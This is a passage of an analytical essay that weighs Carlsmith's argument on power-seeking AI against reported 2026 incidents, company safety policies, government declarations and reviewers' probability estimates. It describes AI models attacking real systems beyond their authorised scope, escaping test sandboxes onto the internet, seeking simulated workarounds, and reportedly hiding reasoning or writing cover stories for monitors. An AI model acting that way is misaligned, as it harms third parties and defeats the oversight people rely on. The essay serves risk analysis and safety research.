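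The disposition was harder to identify. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that interpretation in September. Mythos 5 had clearly described what it found as real in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same findings one at a time to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of them to be real.

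Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. Researchers replayed the run many times from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88% of the replays, up from about 11%, the model acknowledged that the target might be real. But it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. If an honest mistake had caused the behaviour, correcting it should have made more difference. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

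Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and found them to different degrees in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The research model did try to check whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet. It stopped once it realised its error, but this may have been luck, since it carried on in most replays.

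Besides the misconfiguration, the human failures included instructions that didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models were also running without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. It chose to release the second, which did slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. When it later trained a copy with more of these exercises, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best.

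The incidents depended on AI capability, AI disposition and human decisions together. A weaker model would have failed to break in, a more careful one would have stopped, and a properly isolated test would have kept even a reckless model away from real systems. But isolation isn't always an option. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

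### Recklessness and power-seeking

The models gained access that nobody meant them to have, and Mythos 5 also looked for money. These are small forms of power, and the models sought them to help with their tasks, as instrumental convergence would predict. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercises, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. There was no sign that a model sought more access than the exercise seemed to require or tried to keep what it had gained.

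Imagine a courier who runs red lights and takes a stranger's bicycle so that a parcel arrives on time. He is reckless, and he could kill someone. He would be doing something different if he started collecting keys to other people's bicycles in case he needed them later, and lied when the owners asked for them back. Mythos 5, by contrast, stopped immediately in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch. (If it took three more steps after the reminder before the replay began, that fell to 40%, so the reminder was hardly a dependable control.)

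This difference affects which premises the incidents should make us more or less confident in. A reckless system could do a great deal of damage, but the damage counts towards High-impact failures only if it comes from misaligned power-seeking. The incidents bear more directly on Alignment difficulty. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, and people liked using it. It therefore looked attractive to deploy despite its flaw, as premise three describes, though the flaw was recklessness rather than power-seeking. That makes it easier to believe that a tendency to seek power could also get past such checks, even without deliberate deception.

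There is also some evidence that training can make such tendencies worse. Anthropic built a simplified simulation based on an earlier incident involving OpenAI's models and the company Hugging Face. None of the eight released Claude models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38% of runs.

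The length of the task matters too. The exercises lasted a day or two at most, and once a model had found the secret information, it would have had no further use for the access it had gained. An agent told to keep a company profitable for ten years would probably need the same access again. If it were as willing as those models to ignore limits that got in its way, it would have a reason to keep that access and to object when somebody tried to take it back.

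## What evidence bears on what developers and governments will do?

People would stop flying if planes crashed all the time, and Carlsmith expects some of the same caution with AI. If engineers couldn't keep a cleaning robot from killing people's cats, probably nobody would buy it, so few cats would die. Failures are also expensive. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions in cancelled orders. And people who make something that could kill them and their families, such as an engineered virus, have a strong personal reason not to let it out. Anyone who predicts that companies will deploy dangerous AI systems needs to explain why these pressures would fail.

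### How a company might decide

Carlsmith imagines decision-makers who have built an APS system that is practically PS-misaligned, though they may not know it. They can deploy it, run more tests, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think it is that the system is aligned, and on the benefits and downsides they expect in either case.

Developers and governments can be wrong about a system even if it isn't deceiving anyone. They may have put little effort into testing it or be unable to predict where customers will use it. The benefits that tempt them include profit, national power, cures for diseases and the thrill of discovery. They may also want to keep up with a competitor or stop somebody else from getting there first. They have to weigh these incentives against the risk of lawsuits, new regulation, a ruined reputation, and harm to themselves or the public.

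Deploying a misaligned system could still bring some of the expected benefits. A company could earn a lot from the system for two years before the system first sought power, or could expect to catch any misbehaviour while it was still minor. So decision-makers might deploy a system even if they knew it was misaligned.

Carlsmith doesn't suggest that anyone works this out with numbers, but a simple inequality shows how the parts fit together. Let p be the company's confidence that the system is aligned, G what it expects to gain from deploying an aligned system, L what it expects to lose from deploying a misaligned one, and C what it expects to lose by holding back. It should deploy if

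p × G − (1 − p) × L > −C

which is the same as p > (L − C) / (G + L). In the earlier example of a company relying on its safety tests, G was 1, L was 5 and C was zero, so the company needed to be more than 83% confident. All four quantities describe the company's opinions and interests. None of them describes what the AI system wants, although p is an opinion about that.

### What pushes companies towards deploying

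One of Carlsmith's risk factors is externalities, which are harms to people outside the decision. Suppose that deploying a misaligned system would do 5 units of harm to the company and 500 to everyone else. Taking all the harm into account, the company should deploy the system only if it is more than 99.8% confident that the system is aligned, but if it considers only its own losses, it would deploy at 84%. Carlsmith compares this to carbon emissions, though he accepts the large difference that an AI catastrophe could quickly hurt the people who caused it. He finds this only partly reassuring, because a single deployment may add very little to the danger, and because people have often risked their lives for power, glory or scientific discovery.

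Competition raises C. If holding back cost the company 2 units because a rival would take its customers, the confidence it needed would fall from 83% to 50%. The rival faces the same calculation, so each company's haste puts more pressure on the other. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, but they don't seem to keep lowering their safety standards to win, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market have set a high enough minimum.

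The number of developers matters because premise four needs only some of them to deploy misaligned systems. Suppose five companies each have a 40% chance of deploying one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If one of the five committed to never deploying such a system, the chance would fall only to 87%. If a law halved the chance for all five, it would fall to 67%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, but the example shows why one company's caution reduces the risk less than a rule that covers all of them. Carlsmith also worries that developers who spend less on safety will improve their systems faster, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

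Carlsmith's other factors are deception, which can make a misaligned system look safe, and usefulness. The superintelligent chimpanzees described earlier would be so useful that people would find it hard to leave them in the laboratory, even if they strongly suspected the chimpanzees were dangerous. A pandemic would increase G, because the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, and a rival politician who accepted their help would increase C. People would then be willing to take a bigger risk, even though the chimpanzees' desires hadn't changed.

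### The market for agents

Carlsmith's main doubt about the Incentives premise in 2021 was that specialised systems, or systems that don't plan, might do most of the valuable work. Companies now advertise products as agents. For example, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November 2026, as a product, under a headline about "aligned cybersecurity agents".

OpenAI uses agents heavily. It set 10,000 of them to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Its staff use the AI system Codex for programming. OpenAI also predicts, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that AI models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. If that is right, people will have another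 reason to build capable agents, because they will need them to defend against others.

This evidence raises the probability of the Incentives premise. Some of Carlsmith's doubt remains, but it is much harder to believe that nobody will have strong reasons to build planners when companies are already selling them and running thousands of them. Raising the premise from 80% to 95%, while keeping the other 2021 estimates, increases the total from 5.1% to 6.1%. Complete certainty in the premise would increase it only to 6.4%.

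There are also reasons for a smaller change. A product launch shows that a company expects customers, which is weaker evidence than the number of businesses that already depend on agents. Customers who want an agent to find security flaws for a day may have no use for one that pursues a goal for ten years. OpenAI also offers models for particular fields, such as GPT-6 Rosalind for the life sciences, which might seem to support Carlsmith's doubt.

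The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because a specialised product can come from the sort of system that the premise is about. Judging by their names, GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind appear to be versions of a general-purpose model, and Carlsmith expected that training a general agent and then adapting it might be the cheapest way to automate many tasks.

We can't infer what AI agents want from their sales. A bank would buy a good cybersecurity agent whether the agent sincerely cared about the bank's safety or was only waiting for a better opportunity, as long as the bank couldn't tell which.

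### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has twice held up its own work in 2026 because of safety problems. In July, its models got out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy next. In August, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays".

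On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web found a gap in the filtering and sent a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. The pause lasted until 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that it was the company's second in three months.

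The pauses make the High-impact failures premise a little less likely, because that premise requires people to respond badly to warnings. They show that a leading company will give up time and money over a problem that has done limited damage. They also provide a rare measurement of how large an alignment tax a company will accept while racing its competitors. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it monitors.

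The same facts can also support a pessimistic view. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, a small sacrifice compared with losing a year's lead to a competitor. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for it, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. The improvements after July didn't prevent the escape in September. Other companies didn't have to follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. In the example with five companies, making one completely safe would reduce the chance of deployment by only five percentage points, and OpenAI has promised nothing close to that.

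OpenAI's decision to pause is evidence about the company, separate from what the agent's behaviour on 20 September shows about the agent. OpenAI would have had the same reason to stop if its monitors had raised a convincing false alarm, and a less careful company could have kept training an identical model.

### Who decides on a release?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, for example, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves.

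OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which people from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine the alignment of the company's models and the systems that monitor them. In Carlsmith's model, such assessments should make the company's beliefs more accurate, but they do less to change the costs and benefits of deployment. They would therefore help most when a company is about to deploy a bad system by mistake, and least when it understands the risk and wants to take it.

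The reviews make a misaligned system less likely to look attractive to deploy, which lowers the probability of the Alignment difficulty premise. They also make OpenAI less likely to deploy one, which lowers the probability of High-impact failures. The size of both effects depends on who makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject its advice. The leaders, who feel competitive pressure most directly, can therefore overrule the group whose job is to resist it. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

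OpenAI's release of its Astra model was an early test of what a developer will do with a model it considers dangerous. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the top level of cyber risk in the company's framework, and OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for its release. The policy is meant to make powerful models safe enough to use, so people who trust the safeguards will see the release as the policy working, while others will object that Astra was released despite having the highest possible risk rating.

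OpenAI wants "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries will be hard. The September escape illustrates the difficulty, because OpenAI had a safety case for that training run, but it assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

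### When the staff have doubts

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from more than two dozen sources that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest models. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. There is also a debate about keeping future models inside the companies, perhaps while selling some of their capabilities through products for business and science.

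If these doubts lead the companies to hold models back, High-impact failures become less likely. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

But the report could also be evidence for the premise. Several of the employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, or have lost touch with how serious the risks are. In that case, the company would deploy a dangerous system even though some of its staff understood the danger, because they didn't make the decision. This differs from the failure in which a deceptive AI system fools everybody. Mills' sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to know how common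 this fear is.

Some of the sources also say the models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. These reports are second-hand evidence about AI disposition. The argument over whether to release the models is not evidence of disposition, because the staff might be wrong about whether a model would harm anyone.

### Does use inside a company count as deployment?

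Under Carlsmith's definition, a system is deployed when it influences the real world outside development and testing, so a company can deploy one without a public launch. The table applies this definition to OpenAI's three stages.

| Stage | Where the model works | Is it deployment, as Carlsmith defines it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Inside isolated environments, for training, testing and experiments | Not normally. It becomes deployment if the model escapes, or if people start acting on its advice outside the laboratory. |
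| Use by staff | In ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Yes |
| Public release | Wherever individuals and organisations use it | Yes |

A company that let only its own staff use its best model would still have deployed it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards letting staff use a model as a major change in risk, because the model's actions then directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its AI. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

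Lowering the probability of deployment because a model never went on sale is therefore a mistake. A better reason for lowering the probability of premise four could be that the same model might be practically PS-aligned among staff and misaligned in public, since practical PS-alignment depends on the inputs a system receives. A few thousand employees will expose a model to fewer kinds of situation than the public would, and OpenAI monitors everything its most advanced models do for staff.

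This is reassuring only if the staff's inputs are harmless, and they may not be. Employees, unlike ordinary customers, can ask a model to change the software that trains or monitors its successors. A misaligned system seeking lasting influence might prefer that job to answering questions for a hundred million people. Secrecy could also delay correction, because outsiders can't report problems with a model they have never seen.

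### Have people held back from dangerous technology before?

Carlsmith thinks people may well correct AI systems that seek power, and some historical examples support him. Accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should have. Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. Human cloning is a clearer example, since people have avoided it mainly for ethical reasons. He presents these as impressions and hasn't studied the cases closely.

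Carlsmith's main example of people failing to correct a known problem is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. National leaders began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s. When Carlsmith was writing, more than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. He acknowledges that AI accidents could be more sudden than global warming and easier to blame on someone.

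These cases differ in how much people had to give up. Hardly anyone's income depended on cloning people, and a country that closed a nuclear plant could burn coal instead, but fossil fuels were part of almost everything people bought. AI agents have so far been closer to nuclear power in that only a few companies can build the best ones. The more businesses come to rely on them, the more the problem will look like climate change. The growing market that makes the Incentives premise more likely could thus also make Disempowerment more likely, because people would have to give up more to correct problems.

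### Three doubts about warning shots

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if AI progress is gradual, people should notice serious misbehaviour well before it becomes catastrophic, and that they then "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead". Carlsmith has three doubts about this, and events in 2026 bear on all of them.

Carlsmith doubts that recognising a problem is enough to solve it. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Many of its changes since then have made its systems harder to escape from and easier to watch. It has also put more effort into alignment, but says that during research it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. To that extent it has treated the symptoms, which is what Carlsmith feared. Still, better monitoring can be useful while the underlying problem remains. The monitoring flagged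 the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

People then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had said that it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If the September alert had that priority, they took much longer than the target allowed. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This makes Disempowerment slightly less likely, because people can't correct a system that they can't stop. But the control wouldn't reach a copy of the model running outside OpenAI's own infrastructure, and it doesn't make people give the order sooner.

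Carlsmith also expects warnings to become rarer as AI systems get better at predicting what people will detect. If the models that Mills' sources describe really are hiding their reasoning, that decline may have begun, which would raise the probability of Disempowerment. One reason for hope is that researchers noticed, but they can keep doing so only if their methods improve as quickly as the models do.

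His third doubt is that some developers will continue even after everyone has seen the problem. Nothing in 2026 refutes this. The leading companies now talk about "pacing" their work and have signed a joint letter on the subject, but they have kept developing stronger models.

### What have governments done?

Companies can't remove the pressure of competition on their own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for "interventions that shift incentives" and for help with coordination, so that safety can keep up with capability. A cynic would add that a leading company may also welcome rules that are hard for smaller rivals to meet. Nobody is required to follow these proposals.

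The same is true of the Paris Call, a joint declaration of 9 November 2026. Its signatories accept a common responsibility for building safe AI (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The Dutch government labels its version a "diplomatic statement" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies that signed promised shutdown mechanisms, but CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

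The first signatories of a declaration on AI safety were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that seven weeks earlier, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France did not sign that call.

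Talks between the United States and China matter more for competition. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements, and a spoken understanding does not bind either country.

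Some rules bind companies by law, such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to comply with both. It covers released models and, in some cases, models that only OpenAI's staff use, if the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, it noted that some of its internal safety practices go further than the law requires. The company could presumably drop those practices legally.

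The legal duties partly depend on what companies have chosen to promise. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold them accountable, including through reporting requirements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes among the elements such policies share a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the right protections are ready, and an intention to update the policy from time to time. A company could use an update to tighten its commitment to halt, or to loosen it just before it would start to cost money.

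The government responses slightly lower the probability of the High-impact failures and Disempowerment premises. One reading is that three years of growing attention is a faster start than the world made on climate change, and that a law covering every company in a market does more than one company's good intentions. The opposite reading is that the early decades of climate policy also produced statements without obligations, and that the binding AI laws mostly require companies to explain what they are doing. If a government blocked a profitable release over the company's objections, that would be much stronger evidence that governments are willing to correct failures.

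That would be a reason to expect fewer dangerous systems in use, as long as the company couldn't sell them in other countries. But even that wouldn't be evidence about AI disposition, because a government can ban a harmless product or approve a dangerous one.

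## Where do reviewers disagree once the premises are sorted?

Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report agree that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. They disagree much more about how well people would respond once those systems began to cause harm. That is also a question about human decisions, but it is part of premises four and five.

Open Philanthropy asked for the reviews after Carlsmith had finished a draft. Twelve are public, several with his replies. An academic economist wrote another but declined to publish it. The reviewers include four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace) and several people who research or forecast AI risk. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

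The organisation asked reviewers to fill in a form with comments on each part of the argument and a rough probability for each premise. Aschenbrenner (2021) and Garfinkel both answered at length, in separate documents titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI, wrote free-form notes instead, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

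| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
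| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
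| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's row has gaps because he used the three-premise version of the argument. His third credence, also 95%, covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. Anonymous 2 may have misread the Catastrophe premise. The overall figures aren't always the product of the other columns. For example, Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%.

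### How far apart are they on each premise?

The highest overall probability among the reviewers is nearly four million times the lowest. Each overall probability is the product of a reviewer's credences in the premises, so comparing those credences by ratio helps show which premises cause the gap. Raising a credence from 10% to 20% doubles the product, and so does raising one from 40% to 80%.

Taking the natural logarithm of each credence turns equal ratios into equal distances, so both of those moves become distances of about 0.69. The standard deviation of the logarithms then measures how far a typical reviewer is from the middle of the group. A standard deviation of 0.7 means that a typical reviewer is above or below the middle by a factor of about two, and 0.23 means a factor of about 1.3.

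The second column of the next table covers nine reviewers, or eight for Catastrophe, which Wallace left blank. It excludes Soares and Anonymous 2, who didn't give six usable numbers, and Thorstad, whose numbers would outweigh the rest. The third column also excludes the reviewer furthest from the others on each premise. The last column adds Thorstad to the nine.

| Premise | Nine reviewers | Without the furthest outlier | With Thorstad |
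|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.72 | 0.46 (without Wallace) | 0.69 |
| Incentives | 0.23 | 0.20 (without Nanda or Anonymous 1) | 0.46 |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.56 | 0.35 (without Garfinkel) | 2.03 |
| High-impact failures | 0.71 | 0.31 (without Anonymous 1) | 0.69 |
| Disempowerment | 0.53 | 0.39 (without Aschenbrenner) | 1.57 |
| Catastrophe | 0.23 | 0.14 (without Aschenbrenner) | 0.22 |

The ranking of the middle premises depends heavily on individual reviewers. High-impact failures seems to divide the nine reviewers almost as much as Timelines does, but mostly because Anonymous 1 gave it 10%. Adding Thorstad makes Alignment difficulty by far the most disputed premise. The samples are small and Open Philanthropy picked the reviewers, so I wouldn't read much into the difference between 0.56 and 0.53.

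Incentives is one of the two least disputed premises in every column. Some of that agreement may come from anchoring, since the reviewers had read Carlsmith's estimate of 80% and four of the nine repeated it exactly. They also had different reasons for their estimates. Aschenbrenner puts the most weight on how useful APS systems would be, and thinks explosive economic growth may require them. Garfinkel finds only the argument from available techniques very compelling, because he thinks a system with enough experience could learn any useful behaviour without planning.

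Garfinkel also found premises four and five hard to assess separately, because he couldn't tell what sort of trillion-dollar disaster to imagine. Multiplying each reviewer's credences for the two gives the probability that misaligned systems go on to disempower humanity, given the first three premises. The spread of that figure is 0.83, or 0.74 without Anonymous 1, the furthest outlier. Combined credences for two premises usually vary more than credences for one, so it is fairer to compare this spread with that of another pair. Timelines and Incentives together have a spread of 0.67, which falls to 0.43 without Wallace. Reviewers therefore disagree widely about what happens after alignment proves difficult, and this disagreement doesn't depend on one unusual reviewer.

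### Would people respond well?

Much of Soares's 95% credence in Alignment difficulty reflects his view of human decisions rather than AI dispositions. He doesn't expect alignment to be harder than every other technical problem people have faced, but he thinks they will have too little time to solve it after the first team builds a sufficiently capable system and before somebody deploys one.

He imagines developers who catch a system drawing up plans to kill everyone. They retrain it until the plans stop appearing, although critics warn that this may only have hidden the problem. In another example, a government is already running a stolen or leaked copy of an unsafe system, so the developers decide that deploying their own is the lesser risk. Neither system has to look very safe to be deployed. Lifland likewise thinks the six premises miss cases in which people deploy systems that aren't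 even superficially attractive.

Carlsmith finds the second example easy to imagine. He expects a much stronger reaction to the first, at least if the head of a company saw the plans. He also points out that incompetence can make people too cautious, as it may have done with nuclear power.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about warning shots. Soares calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicts that it won't even lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Only a handful of academics defend that research, whereas huge businesses would defend AI. Carlsmith calls the Covid-19 example "fairly compelling", but imagines a rogue AI crashing the financial system and killing 50 million people before anyone can stop it. He thinks that could lead to research bans and even threats to bomb computing centres.

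Soares accepts that such a disaster might be enough, but doesn't expect one, because few systems would be strong enough to do that much harm and too weak to kill everybody. So part of the apparent dispute about human decisions is about AI capability. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the point, and said he had been thinking about revising his credence in Disempowerment because a trillion dollars of damage and a complete takeover might be more closely linked than he had assumed.

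Kokotajlo, like Soares, expects the world to respond badly, and sees many ways that useful warnings might never arrive. Anonymous 1 expects warnings and corrections to prevent most high-impact failures, and so gives such failures a 10% probability, but thinks disempowerment is 90% likely if they happen. This reviewer also objects to Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, since far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build an APS system. Anonymous 2 suggests that human misuse of AI might provide warnings before any system seeks power for itself.

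Nanda wanted warning shots to have their own premise, which would have made these disagreements much easier to see. He also thought Carlsmith explained deployment too much by people rationally weighing pros and cons, and too little by their biases.

Aschenbrenner also cites the pandemic, but as evidence for optimism. He thinks societies are far too cautious about new technology, so he expects them to take extraordinary steps against AI systems that go wrong. Governments suspended a Covid vaccine because of extremely rare side effects. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected volunteers, although an earlier vaccine would have given a country a large advantage over its rivals.

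He and Soares are both right about what happened, but their examples differ. A regulator has to approve a vaccine before the public can have it, while virus research often goes ahead unless somebody steps in. Companies in 2026 can generally release an AI model without government approval, so in this respect AI is closer to Soares's example of virus research.

### Can competition keep AI systems in check?

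Aschenbrenner's other reason for optimism is that he thinks competition already does a good job of restraining powerful agents whose objectives most people don't share, such as China and Amazon. In his view, a misaligned APS system would face the same competition, along with specialised AI systems for cyber-defence and a navy that could intercept shipments of computer chips. He thinks AI could overcome these obstacles only if one system leapt far ahead of the world or many systems deceived people together for years.

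Carlsmith replies that AI systems could hold one another in check while humans lost to all of them. Humans compete with each other constantly, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them. He imagines evenly matched AI systems, each trying to maximise the clicks on a different website. None can defeat the others, and people can't compete with any of them.

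Competition therefore protects people only if they stay competitive, and Carlsmith describes two ways they might:

- They learn to build aligned APS systems that are as capable as the misaligned ones.
- They can't do that, but other advantages make up for it, such as control of chips, existing weapons, simpler AI tools and misaligned systems that still do useful work.

He would be happy with the first, but it depends on solving the alignment problem without too high an alignment tax. He thinks the second would be a temporary fix at best, because the misaligned systems would keep improving. He sees his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner as being about how much the second would achieve.

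This is mostly a disagreement about relative capability, but human decisions still matter. A navy can intercept chips only if a government is sure enough of the danger to give the order, and Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to buy computing power, steal it or talk people into providing it. He also doesn't think the systems need to conspire, because if nobody knows how to align an APS system, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

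Aschenbrenner's numbers only partly reflect his objections. He accepts Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment difficulty, but he mostly has in mind systems that are only slightly misaligned, such as one that might pursue a sensible version of economic growth while neglecting opera. He thinks people would fight a system with terrible objectives and probably win, so any system that did take over would most likely be only slightly misaligned. This is one of his two reasons for giving Catastrophe only 50%, so his doubt about a value claim rests partly on a prediction about human decisions. Carlsmith answers that people would usually lose control because they couldn't stop the process, however much they wanted to.

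The other reason is that AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality. Carlsmith doubts that training a system to maximise clicks would do the same. Tarsney, whose estimate is 80%, raises a different possibility, that humans were morally wrong to refuse the systems power.

Most of Aschenbrenner's comments are about correction and catastrophe, but the Timelines premise has the largest single effect on his overall probability. If he used Carlsmith's 65% for that premise instead of his own 25%, his overall probability would rise from 0.5% to about 1.3%.

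### Would trained systems seek power?

Garfinkel largely agrees with Carlsmith about deployment. Carlsmith's discussion of why people might knowingly use misaligned systems changed his mind more than anything else in the report. His overall probability estimate is low partly because he isn't convinced that training would produce dangerous dispositions, and he calls Alignment difficulty the most important point of disagreement.

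He asks the reader to imagine a toy car that can either turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on opens up a huge number of possible journeys, so for nearly any randomly chosen goal, that is the best first move. But if people penalise the car whenever it starts its engine, it will quickly learn not to. Giving the car finer control of its speed multiplies the possible journeys again, and training is exactly as easy as before. The number of goals that power would serve tells us little about how hard it is to train a system not to seek it. (Both Thorstad and Tarsney have since made related points about theorems on randomly chosen goals.)

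A real APS system would face far more varied choices than the car, and training might not cover them. Garfinkel accepts this, but thinks ordinary training errors wouldn't turn a helpful assistant into a world conqueror. A system might learn to avoid violence in general but learn to avoid only one particular fire exit. It would then misbehave in a new building without seeking power. He isn't sure whether a catastrophe from a useful AI system is more like a plane crash or more like exploding trousers. Anyone could make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers has that result.

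Carlsmith replies that his main worry is that people might reward good behaviour from a system that behaves well only because it wants power later, not that they would reward visibly bad behaviour. Training would then strengthen the reasoning behind the good behaviour. He concedes that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", and says one of his main sources of hope is that penalising power-seeking directly might work.

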